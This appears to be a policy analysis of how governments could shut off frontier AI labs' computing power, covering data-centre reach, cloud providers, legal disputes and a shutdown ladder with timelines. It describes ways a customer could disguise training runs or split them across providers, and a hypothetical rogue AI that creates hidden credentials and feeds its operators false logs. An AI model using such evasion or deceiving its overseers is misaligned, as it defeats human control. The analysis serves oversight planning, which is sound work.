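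That list leaves out a large part of OpenAI's hardware. At the end of 2025, the four listed sites that OpenAI was using had about 980,000 H100-equivalents in total, and it shared two of them with Microsoft. Even if OpenAI had used every chip at all four, that would have been only 56% of its estimated total, so at least 44% was at sites that Epoch AI had not linked to OpenAI. A government could ask OpenAI and its providers for the addresses, but an outsider can't tell how many of those sites are abroad.

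Anthropic's known sites are all in the US too. In addition to New Carlisle and the two Colossus sites, Epoch AI lists two Amazon campuses in Mississippi and a New York site where the cloud provider Fluidstack owns the chips. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites, so Anthropic may also serve customers from data centres abroad that are missing from it.

It is harder to establish which chips the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses. Reports have widely linked its training to Huawei chips, but Hugging Face found no confirmation in DeepSeek's own model documentation. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that one of these chips has about half the computing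 power of an H100. The cluster would therefore equal about 78,000 H100s, or about 8% of Abilene's computing power.

### Territory, company and supplier

A state can have leverage over chips because they are in its territory, because it has authority over the company that owns or uses them, or because it controls the supply of new ones. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly distinguish the countries where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters from the countries where the work happens, and warn that neither connection gives a government control by itself. A government may lack the legal power to close a building on its own territory.

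A state has the most direct reach over chips on its own territory. Even if everyone refuses to cooperate, it can send police to the building where the chips are or have the electricity cut. This reach covers every chip in the country, whoever owns it, but stops at the border.

A government can order a provider based in its country to suspend a customer worldwide, or order the developer to stop its own work. This matters most for the US. Epoch AI estimated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This share overlaps with the 72% on American soil, because most of these companies' chips are in the US. The extra reach comes from sites abroad, such as Oracle's at Batam in Indonesia, which had about 84,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2026. The US could reach those chips by giving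 Oracle an order, even though American officials could not enter the building.

A government that reaches chips through a company depends on someone abroad to comply. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that enforcing a state's laws on computers in another country can be difficult, and that the other country may contest it. If Indonesia told Oracle's local staff to keep the machines running, Oracle would have opposite orders from two governments.

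A state has supplier reach if it controls chips, the machines and parts needed to make them, or the software updates that keep them working. The US has used this power the most. Before Washington proposed worldwide chip rules in January 2025, exporters already needed a US licence to send AI chips to the UAE, whether Microsoft or G42 was building the data centre, as Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Taiwan could have even more power over new chips, since TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. The Netherlands has control earlier in the supply chain, through its restrictions on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

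Refusing to supply chips leaves the installed ones running, but it can have a large effect over a few years. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the US sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the controls.

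All three kinds of reach can apply to the same machines. At Sines in Portugal, the British cloud provider Nscale owns chips that Microsoft uses. Portugal could close the building, Britain could give orders to Nscale, and the US could give orders to Microsoft or block replacement chips.

### A worked example

A hypothetical lab rents 1 million identical accelerators, with 700,000 in country A, 200,000 in country B and 100,000 in country C. All the cloud providers that own the accelerators are based in A.

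A state with only territorial reach covers the share of the lab's chips inside its borders. If the providers also obey A's orders abroad, A gains the 20% of the chips in B and the 10% in C. B and C gain nothing because they have no providers of their own.

| State | Coverage by territory alone | Coverage with company reach added | Chips still running if this state acts alone, using both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
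| A | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 800,000 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 900,000 |

If A could not shut off the last 30% of the lab's accelerators, the lab would keep 300,000 of them. If these were H100s, they would exceed the capacity of any single data centre in early 2025. Shutting them off too would leave the lab with nothing to train on, at least until it found another provider.

The 100% figure assumes that B and C don't resist. If B ordered the providers' local staff to keep the machines in B running and they obeyed, A's coverage would fall to 80%. It would also fall to 80% if a company based in B owned the chips there, as G42 does in the UAE. If the lab were based in A, A could still order it to stop using the chips in B, but that would work only if the lab obeyed. A shutdown power is most useful when the lab is refusing to obey or has lost control of its system.

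Coverage also leaves out what the chips are doing, which the lab knows but B may not. Suppose the lab's most important training run is in B. Although B has only 20% of the chips, it can halt that run, at least until the lab restarts it from a saved copy elsewhere. If B's machines only answer customers' requests, shutting them down will probably make the service slower or unavailable for some users while training in A continues.

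### What each government could stop

The US could halt an American frontier developer. It hosts nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's known computing power, and both developers and most of their providers are American. The US is country A in the example, probably with more than 70% of the computing power on its own soil. The main reason for doubt is the chips that nobody has publicly located, but American companies own or rent most of those too, so US officials could at least demand a list of them.

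Stargate UAE is a partial exception, because an Emirati company owns the chips on Emirati soil. American officials would have to go through OpenAI or threaten to withhold future chips. How much this matters depends on how fast OpenAI grows elsewhere. If OpenAI's total computing power doubles every year from the end of 2025, the 2 million H100-equivalents planned in the UAE would be about 29% of the total by the start of 2028. If it quadruples every year, as it roughly did in 2024 and 2025, they would be about 7%.

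China has similar control over its own developers, and may soon have more over DeepSeek, whose planned cluster would be in Inner Mongolia and use a Chinese company's chips. Chinese officials would have more trouble cutting off a developer that rents chips abroad, though they could still give orders to the company and its staff.

Neither the US nor China could quickly halt the other's AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no known data centres in China for the government to close. China might try to disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, but Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US. The US can slow Chinese labs over several years by restricting what they buy. It has less and less to withhold from a lab that uses Huawei chips, apart from the foreign memory Huawei needs to mass-produce them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than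 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without that memory.

Britain could close data centres within its borders and give orders to British providers such as Nscale. That could stop local services, but it would have almost no effect on OpenAI's or Anthropic's training. Pilz and colleagues describe Britain's and Germany's roles in AI supercomputing as marginal.

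A typical EU state is in much the same position, although some plan to host many more chips. Sines, Portugal, had only about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, but Epoch AI projects 470,000 by late 2027. The Netherlands is unusual because ASML is based there, so the Dutch government could slow the world's production of advanced chips. That would take a long time to affect any particular lab, and it would hurt every other lab too.

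Among small host countries, the UAE has the best chance of reaching a significant part of a frontier developer's hardware. The data center will be on its territory, and a local company will own the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers just as electricity, building permits and public tolerance are becoming harder to get in the US. If more construction moves to the Gulf for those reasons, a smaller share of the hardware will be on US territory. On current plans, though, the UAE could stop OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi, but the American sites would keep running.

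### Whether a small host gains leverage

A host that can't stop a lab might still be able to bargain with it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that if a continent owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power, foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off its access to AI models, because it could retaliate.

Losing 10% or 20% of its chips would set a fast-growing lab back by only a month or two, so the threat of such a loss is weak. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, a lab that could put all its new chips elsewhere would return to its old size in less than four weeks after losing 10% of its chips, and in about eight weeks after losing 20%. It would still be smaller than it would have been without the loss.

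The hardware gives a host government more to bargain with. Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, most of it for the chips and network equipment. A government that seized a foreign company's site could cost the company billions of dollars. Machines that serve a model also need a working copy of its weights, so the government might get the model too if the lab's encryption failed. The UAE has less to gain from seizing chips at Stargate UAE, because G42 already owns them.

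A host can probably use this threat only once, because developers would be reluctant to build there again and the US could refuse to license more chips. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power more than triples each year. At that rate, a country that got no new chips would have less than a third of its original share after a year. Small hosts therefore have some leverage over the terms on which a lab operates in their country, such as local access, prices and safety rules, but much less over whether it trains its next model.

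## Cloud providers and the other companies in between

A government that wants to shut off a lab's chips will usually start by ordering the company that runs them to do it. Police who entered a data centre would need the operator's staff to tell them which of the nearly identical machines the lab was using. The operator can stop those machines without interrupting its other customers, and a single order can cover many sites, including some abroad. But the government then depends on a company that may lose a lot of money by obeying.

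### Four jobs for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave the founding account of how governments could use these companies. They compare cloud providers with banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. Their term "compute provider" also covers a technology company that supplies only its own lab, so that a developer can't escape the rules by calling its use internal. They propose four roles:

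- A securer protects model weights and other secrets from theft. This matters for a shutdown because a thief could run a stolen model on chips that no order to the lab's own providers would reach.
- A record keeper stores information about who used which hardware and for how long. Investigators can use it after an incident to trace a system to its developer.
- A verifier checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their work matches what they have declared.
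- An enforcer limits or refuses access to customers who break the rules.

Cloud providers can already cut off a customer's whole account, and they often do. They can also take milder steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips a customer may use. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which providers promise not to do unless the law compels them or the machines need repair. Amazon could therefore obey an order to stop serving Anthropic, but to stop one version of Claude, Anthropic's model, it would need Anthropic to identify the right machines or would have to stop everything in the account.

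### Telling training from inference

If a government wants to halt a lab's training but leave its public service running, the cloud provider has to work out which machines are doing which job. It can't normally read the customer's code, but it can see a good deal from outside. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that providers often already collect data on how busy the chips are and how machines communicate, which helps them improve their service.

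A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a very fast internal network is probably training a large model. During training, the chips stay about equally busy for long periods, exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and send little data outside the network. During inference, the load tends to rise and fall with user demand.

Providers can also use their bills to estimate the size of a job:

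operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed used × time

A cloud provider could tell from billing records alone that some customers hadn't reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 34% of that speed, 40,000 of them would perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, though Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 chips. A customer who rented only 4,000 H100s for 90 days couldn't have reached the threshold even at full speed.

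It is much harder to be sure what a large customer is doing. Researchers have trained software on records of more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten types of AI model, with 95% accuracy. However, distinguishing training from inference is a different task, and the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time in both directions would catch nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

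The patterns also change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is harder to distinguish from inference because much of its computing goes into generating the attempts, which is itself inference. A customer could also disguise its work by using unusual number formats, adding outside traffic or running deliberately inefficient code. These methods waste capacity on expensive chips, which probably deters an ordinary company more than a hostile state.

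A lab can also split its work among providers. If it rents 40,000 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, each provider sees only a third of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the amount. They also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical, because a lab would need more than ten large providers to stay below it with each. That argument is good for secret training runs, but known labs already use several providers for ordinary business reasons, and each provider sees only its own part of the work.

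Confidential computing might eventually let providers check more about what customers run. The chip hides the customer's code and data from the provider but can certify selected facts, such as which safety test the customer ran. The H100 has the necessary hardware, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated these uses in commercial operation.

This matters mainly when the government wants to be selective or doesn't yet know which customer is dangerous. If it wants to shut down everything a famous lab does, the provider already knows who the customer is.

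### Rules for identifying customers

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report the existence and location of very large AI clusters. Early in 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a very large model.

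The proposal had large gaps. It didn't cover American customers, although most leading labs are American. Officials could have made a provider restrict a foreign account, but only for malicious cyber activity. According to Heim and colleagues, officials had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

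Providers collect names, payment details and internet addresses for business reasons, but a customer can fake much of this information. Closer checks would be practical for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. These checks would do little to stop somebody who rents a few dozen chips to run a stolen copy of such a model, because Heim and colleagues deliberately exclude small customers from their proposal.

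### The account, the keys and the plug

Who can carry out an order to shut off a lab depends on how the lab gets its chips. Three kinds of control matter: control of the lab's account on the machines, control of the administrator keys to their software, and physical control of their power and cables.

| Arrangement | Account | Keys | Plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | Cloud provider | Lab, with the provider controlling at least the network | Cloud provider or its landlord |
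| Lab's own data centre | Lab or its parent company | Lab or its parent company | Lab or its parent company |
| Colocation | Building operator, for space and power only | Lab | Building operator |
| Resold capacity | Reseller for the lab, larger provider for the reseller | Lab, with the reseller or larger provider controlling the network | Larger provider or its landlord |

When a lab rents cloud computing, the provider can usually cut off access even if the lab objects. Some labs rent "bare metal" and manage all the software on the machines themselves, but the provider still controls the network. If the provider refuses to cut off the lab, the building's landlord may be able to do so. At Abilene, for example, the government would need only Oracle or the building's operator to obey.

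Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' data centres, so the order would go to the company the government wants to stop. If that company refuses, no independent operator can act in its place, and officials have to cut the site off from outside. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in such cases, since a parent company and its lab have strong reasons to cover for each other.

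In colocation, the operator may know almost nothing about the customer's work, but it can switch off the customer's section of the building and measure its electricity use. In research on other kinds of heavy computing, software given only power consumption data could identify jobs about as accurately as software given more information. The operator might therefore notice a large training run, though it would be rash to rely on this. If the operator refuses to switch the customer off, the government has to persuade the customer or cut the electricity supply from outside.

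Resold capacity is the easiest to miss. If a lab rents from a small company that rents from Amazon, and a government orders Amazon to suspend the lab, Amazon may find no account in the lab's name. The reseller could identify the right machines, but it might be abroad or refuse to help. Amazon could then suspend the reseller, but that would also cut off the reseller's other customers. If the lab used a tenth of the reseller's chips, nine-tenths of the chips shut off would have been serving other customers.

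### Copies in other customers' accounts

Suspending a lab's account doesn't stop copies of its models that run under other customers' contracts, and the lab may have little control over those copies. For example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic merely supplies Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Once the model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. Anthropic can limit the military's use of it only by contract.

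If the president ordered Anthropic to switch off Claude everywhere, Anthropic couldn't switch off those copies. The order would have to go to the contractor, the cloud provider or the military. Military systems are unusually isolated, and a cloud company that offers a lab's model to ordinary businesses could probably withdraw it from all of them at once. But officials would first need a list of every company that hosts a copy. They would also need to find the machines of any customers who hold the weights themselves, as in the Brown University white paper's example.

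### When providers have cut customers off

Several recent disputes show how providers behave when political or legal pressure brings them into conflict with a customer. None of these customers was an AI developer, but a provider's main tool against one would also be control of the account.

In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, Microsoft suspended its services to the Indian refiner, whose largest shareholder is the Russian oil company Rosneft. Employees lost access to their email and company data and used an Indian service, Rediff, to communicate, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity. It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported, and asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services.

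The court issued notice of the case on a Monday, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). This was less than two weeks after the sanctions. The judges never had to decide whether Microsoft had been right. ThePrint reported that they recorded the immediate problem as over and left Nayara free to return to court if it recurred. An American company had cut off an Indian customer because of European law, then reversed itself after an Indian court became involved. A lab with chips in several countries could also try asking a local court for help.

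The case of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is less clear. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who then lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft said it was in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", but never suspended services to the ICC itself. When heise online published *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, it was still disputed who had disconnected Khan. Microsoft later corrected its evidence to a British parliamentary committee and maintained that the ICC had made the decisions about access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

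If Microsoft's account is right, the customer's own administrators did the disconnecting, so the case is poor evidence that Microsoft would cut off an entire institution. In other cases where a company seems to have obeyed a government quickly, the provider may likewise never have had to use its own controls.

Providers sometimes restrict services on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a review that followed a *Guardian* article. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith (2025), the company's vice chair and president, told employees that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and decided for itself what to offer customers. The decision came about seven weeks after the article, which might be fast enough to enforce a contract but is too slow for an emergency.

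Microsoft has also promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, including in court, according to Fortune. A large provider that refuses an order will therefore probably challenge it in court, and the machines may keep running while a judge considers the case.

### The Pentagon's order against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government came close to threatening a frontier lab's access to chips, though not explicitly. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

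Read literally, those words covered renting chips to Anthropic. Amazon, which runs the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, also sells cloud services to the US military. If Amazon had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost about 800,000 H100-equivalents at today's count. This would not have required a kill-switch law or a visit by officials to a data centre.

The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to issue such a broad ban. The judge, Rita Lin, thought the ban could still have had a practical effect, because the Pentagon could quietly stop giving contracts to companies that ignored it. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) blocked the ban on 26 March, with a seven-day delay, so the ban was nominally in place for about five weeks. On 27 August the same court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation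 for Anthropic's public criticism.

Alongside the ban, the Pentagon issued two formal designations, both narrower than the ban. One kept Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems. Lin found that the statute behind it didn't let Hegseth make all defence contractors drop the company, and struck the designation down as well. The other designation relied on a 2018 supply chain security law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both designations concern what the military and its contractors buy from Anthropic, not what they sell to it. Amazon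 may have to keep Claude out of its defence work, but the ruling doesn't stop it from renting chips to Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's customers stopped using its models. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended the models on its platform for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures. Lin's account of the harm describes frightened customers, contractors and investors, but no provider that withdrew chips. Epoch AI still listed Anthropic at New Carlisle in November.

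The dispute shows that officials can threaten a lab through its suppliers' other contracts, and that a court might need a month to stop them. A lab could survive that month much more easily without some of its government customers than without chips. The dispute doesn't show what Amazon would have done if the Pentagon had insisted.

In April the appeals court weighed interference with military purchasing during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Losing most of its chips would harm Anthropic far more and would also affect its customers, so a judge might be more willing to intervene.

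### Few providers, tangled interests

Concentrated ownership should make enforcement easier, since an official might need to contact only a handful of companies. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer providers able to host frontier AI than there are banks.

To cut off an AI lab, a government would often have to call on cloud providers that have a stake in it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and labs with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress. US competition officials opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024.

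A provider can also be a rival of the lab it supplies. Google competes with Anthropic, and SpaceXAI rents data centre capacity to Anthropic while developing its own models. A rival might respond to a vague order by cutting off more than the government asked for, and then be slow to restore service. Broad, prolonged cutoffs would help in an emergency, but they would also give competitors a reason to encourage orders against each other.

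These conflicts seem most dangerous when providers do work nobody else can see, such as reporting a suspicious training run. Once a government issues a formal order, a provider that ignores it risks penalties and public blame, and officials can check whether the machines have stopped. I expect large providers to obey most clear, lawful orders, even against a lab they have invested in, but to report on that lab less reliably.

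The money at stake for a cloud provider varies widely. Nayara was a small customer for Microsoft, but if OpenAI had to stop for good, Oracle would have to find another tenant for its $40 billion of chips at Abilene. Oracle would have good reason to ask a court for a delay, even if it expected to lose the case.

Using several providers also makes it harder for the government to shut a lab off completely, because every provider has to obey. Suppose a lab rents equal shares of its chips from five companies, and each has a 90% chance of obeying on the first day, independently of the others. On average the order will cut off 90% of the chips that day, but the chance that all five companies obey is only 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the lab keeps at least a fifth of its chips.

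A government also can't easily punish a provider by taking its business elsewhere, because public services and the military depend on the same few clouds. It can do more by preparing. Heim and colleagues say enforcement still needs formal rules on when a developer loses access, channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between them. A provider that has agreed to these in advance will find it harder to claim it didn't understand the order.

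## The steps of a shutdown and how long they take

A cooperative data centre operator can probably stop a lab's chips within minutes. If the operator refuses and officials cut the building off from the grid, backup power may keep the chips running for hours or days. These estimates exclude the time needed before the order to notice the problem, find the machines and reach the people who run them. Afterwards, officials have to check that the machines have stopped and make sure nobody restarts them.

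### The six rungs

Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using its model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and other credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
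| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is a problem |
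| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses chips outside the US |

The first three steps rely heavily on the developer, so they do little against a lab that defies the government. In that case, officials would start with the companies that run the machines. Ordering a cloud provider to close the lab's account falls somewhere between the second and fourth steps.

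Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the upper rungs might fail and leave only the power cut. The developer may be unwilling to act because of commercial or legal worries, or unable to act because the system is acting by itself. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI system might cause several of these failures at once, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

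They think a power cut would be most useful in a mid-level emergency, when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable machines but no developer can shut down the software. If civilisation were threatened, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. If a human is misusing the system, or it has merely broken down, officials can still order its owner to act.

### A case in which the early steps fail

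Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what to cancel. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

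In this case, the first three steps have failed, but the system is running on machines the firm leases, in a building whose operator can switch off the firm's section. If the operator cooperates, the shutdown is easy, and nearly all the delay comes from the weeks before anyone knew there was a problem. Officials would need to cut grid power only if the operator refused or they couldn't reach it. The case is therefore a stronger argument for detecting such systems early and keeping the operator's contact details on hand than for a power switch.

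### Finding the machines and reaching the operator

An emergency shutdown starts with finding the hardware the system is running on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The address usually leads to a network company or cloud provider, whose records lead to a customer. The operator then has to match that customer to particular racks of machines. Each of these steps may involve a different organisation, and a false name or a reseller can stop the trace.

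Barnett and colleagues call shutting down data centres "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI system is confined to them, but warn that tracing a rogue system could be very difficult or effectively impossible. The search is much shorter when the target is a known lab, though officials still need a complete list of its sites.

The operator also has to be sure the order is real, so careful staff will want to call back on a number they already have. They then need to know which circuits supply the customer and whether anything else uses them. All this might take a few minutes if the lab is famous and the operator is well prepared, but it could take days if neither is true.

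### Stopping the jobs

Companies have tested how fast an operator can reduce an AI cluster's work, though their purpose was to help the electrical grid. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial in London on a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs. While the cluster was training models and running batches of inference, grid companies asked for cuts in its electricity use, sometimes without warning. Software then limited the power of some chips and paused or delayed less important jobs.

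In one surprise test, modelled on a real emergency in 2019, the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut power use by 40% in about a minute. The most important jobs kept running at nearly full speed. The software could tell which jobs to slow down and which to leave alone, so the tests are useful evidence about how precise this kind of control can be.

The trial is weaker evidence about stopping a whole lab. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, the company behind the software, and the cluster used about 130 kilowatts, roughly one eight-thousandth of what the computers at New Carlisle can draw. Nobody tried to shut the cluster down completely. A full stop is simpler in one respect, since the software doesn't have to protect any jobs. It therefore seems realistic for prepared staff at a large site to stop the jobs within minutes, though making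 sure none restarts would take longer.

#### What training loses

A stopped training run loses only the work done since the developer last saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights. Suppose a lab saves one every 30 minutes during a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s. A sudden stop destroys 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 chip-hours, which is about 0.01% of the run. The lab loses almost nothing if its staff save a checkpoint just before the stop.

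A brief stop therefore does little lasting damage to a lab. This makes it easier for a government to act on a suspicion, because it can let the run continue if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It also means a two-week shutdown delays the model by only about two weeks.

#### What inference loses

When inference stops, users lose the service at once unless another site takes over. Williams and colleagues also tested such a transfer, moving 10% of live inference traffic from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois when electricity was in short supply. Both clusters already had the same model loaded, so the software only had to redirect users' requests.

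A developer could respond to the loss of a data centre in the same way. If it serves a model from five equal sites and each is 70% busy, losing one leaves the other four about 88% busy, and users may hardly notice. If it loses two, the remaining three have about 17% more work than they can handle, so some users will have to wait or go without. This spare capacity keeps the service reliable, but it also means a government that wants to stop the model may achieve very little by closing one building, even if there are no hidden copies.

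### Cutting a site off from outside

If the operator won't act, officials can try to cut the site's network connections. Colgan and colleagues point out that this requires reaching many private companies, and that the legal powers for it are ill-suited, untested or both. Large data centres usually buy connections from several carriers so that one broken cable won't take them offline. If a shutdown order misses one of those carriers, the remaining connection may be enough for an AI system to keep breaking into hospital computers.

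Cutting the power avoids this problem because chips can't run without electricity, but Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), which covers their work, notes that the obstacles are primarily legal. The main practical obstacle is backup power.

#### What happened in Virginia

According to Colgan and colleagues, on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connections. Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has had three large events of this kind since 2024:

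- On 10 July 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data centres left the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* gives the number of sites in its title, while Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put it at about 70.
- On 17 February 2025 about 40 more left at once. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, estimates that they were using about 1,500 megawatts. The chief engineer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, said 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.
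- On 22 July 2026 about 3,800 megawatts left, the most PJM has ever seen.

None of these was a deliberate shutdown. The 2024 event began with six grid faults, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Data centres are sensitive to the voltage dips such faults cause, and NERC's *Incident Review* found that they responded by switching to their own backup systems. No utility disconnected them, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the review.

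Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 megawatts, came on the third dip. Power Magazine reports that equipment inside the data centres counts disturbances, typically switches to backup power after three within a minute, and stays on it until somebody reconnects the site by hand. The load didn't return to the grid for hours.

These events are good evidence that backup power can take over at dozens of sites at once and run them for hours. They are weaker evidence about how long a site can hold out against a government, because the grid was still available and operators could reconnect whenever they were ready, so none had to test how long its fuel would last.

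Backup power can also fail to prevent an outage. *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 a power failure at a Google Cloud data centre in London seriously disrupted its services. Cutting the grid might therefore cause an outage despite the backup power, but an official would be unwise to count on it.

#### A timeline for one site

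A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. If its grid supply fails, batteries power the machines immediately. Backup generators start a few seconds later, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that diesel generators remain the standard for long outages because they start quickly and their fuel stores a lot of energy.

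How long backup generators can run depends on how much fuel the site stores. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models sites with diesel generators that can carry the full load and enough fuel for the outages their designers expect. Real sites may have much more fuel or much less. The timeline below assumes 48 hours of fuel. Microsoft ran a data centre for that long in 2023 on a 1.5-megawatt hydrogen fuel cell system, an unusually long test.

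| Time | Officials cut the grid and the operator resists | The operator stops the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | Batteries carry the full load, and no job stops | Software starts pausing jobs and limiting the chips' power |
| A few seconds later | Generators start, then take over from the batteries | Power use is falling |
| About a minute | All 100,000 chips are running | Power use is down 40%, if the site is as fast as the London cluster |
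| A few hours | All 100,000 chips are running | Staff have stopped the remaining jobs and switched off the racks |
| 48 hours | The tanks are empty, unless someone has refilled them | The chips are still off |

Officials could shorten the wait by blocking fuel deliveries. Large diesel generators burn roughly 270 litres for each megawatt-hour, so this site would need about 35,000 litres an hour, or about one road tanker. Police could easily spot that many tankers arriving, but the site could keep running until it used up the fuel already in its tanks.

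The operator could also make its fuel last longer by running fewer machines. If it cut the site's power use to a tenth, 48 hours of fuel would last 20 days. The remaining power would be enough for about 10,000 H100s. The cut would cripple a large training run, but one copy of a leading model needs only a few dozen chips, so the site could keep hundreds of copies running for almost three weeks.

#### Sites with their own power stations

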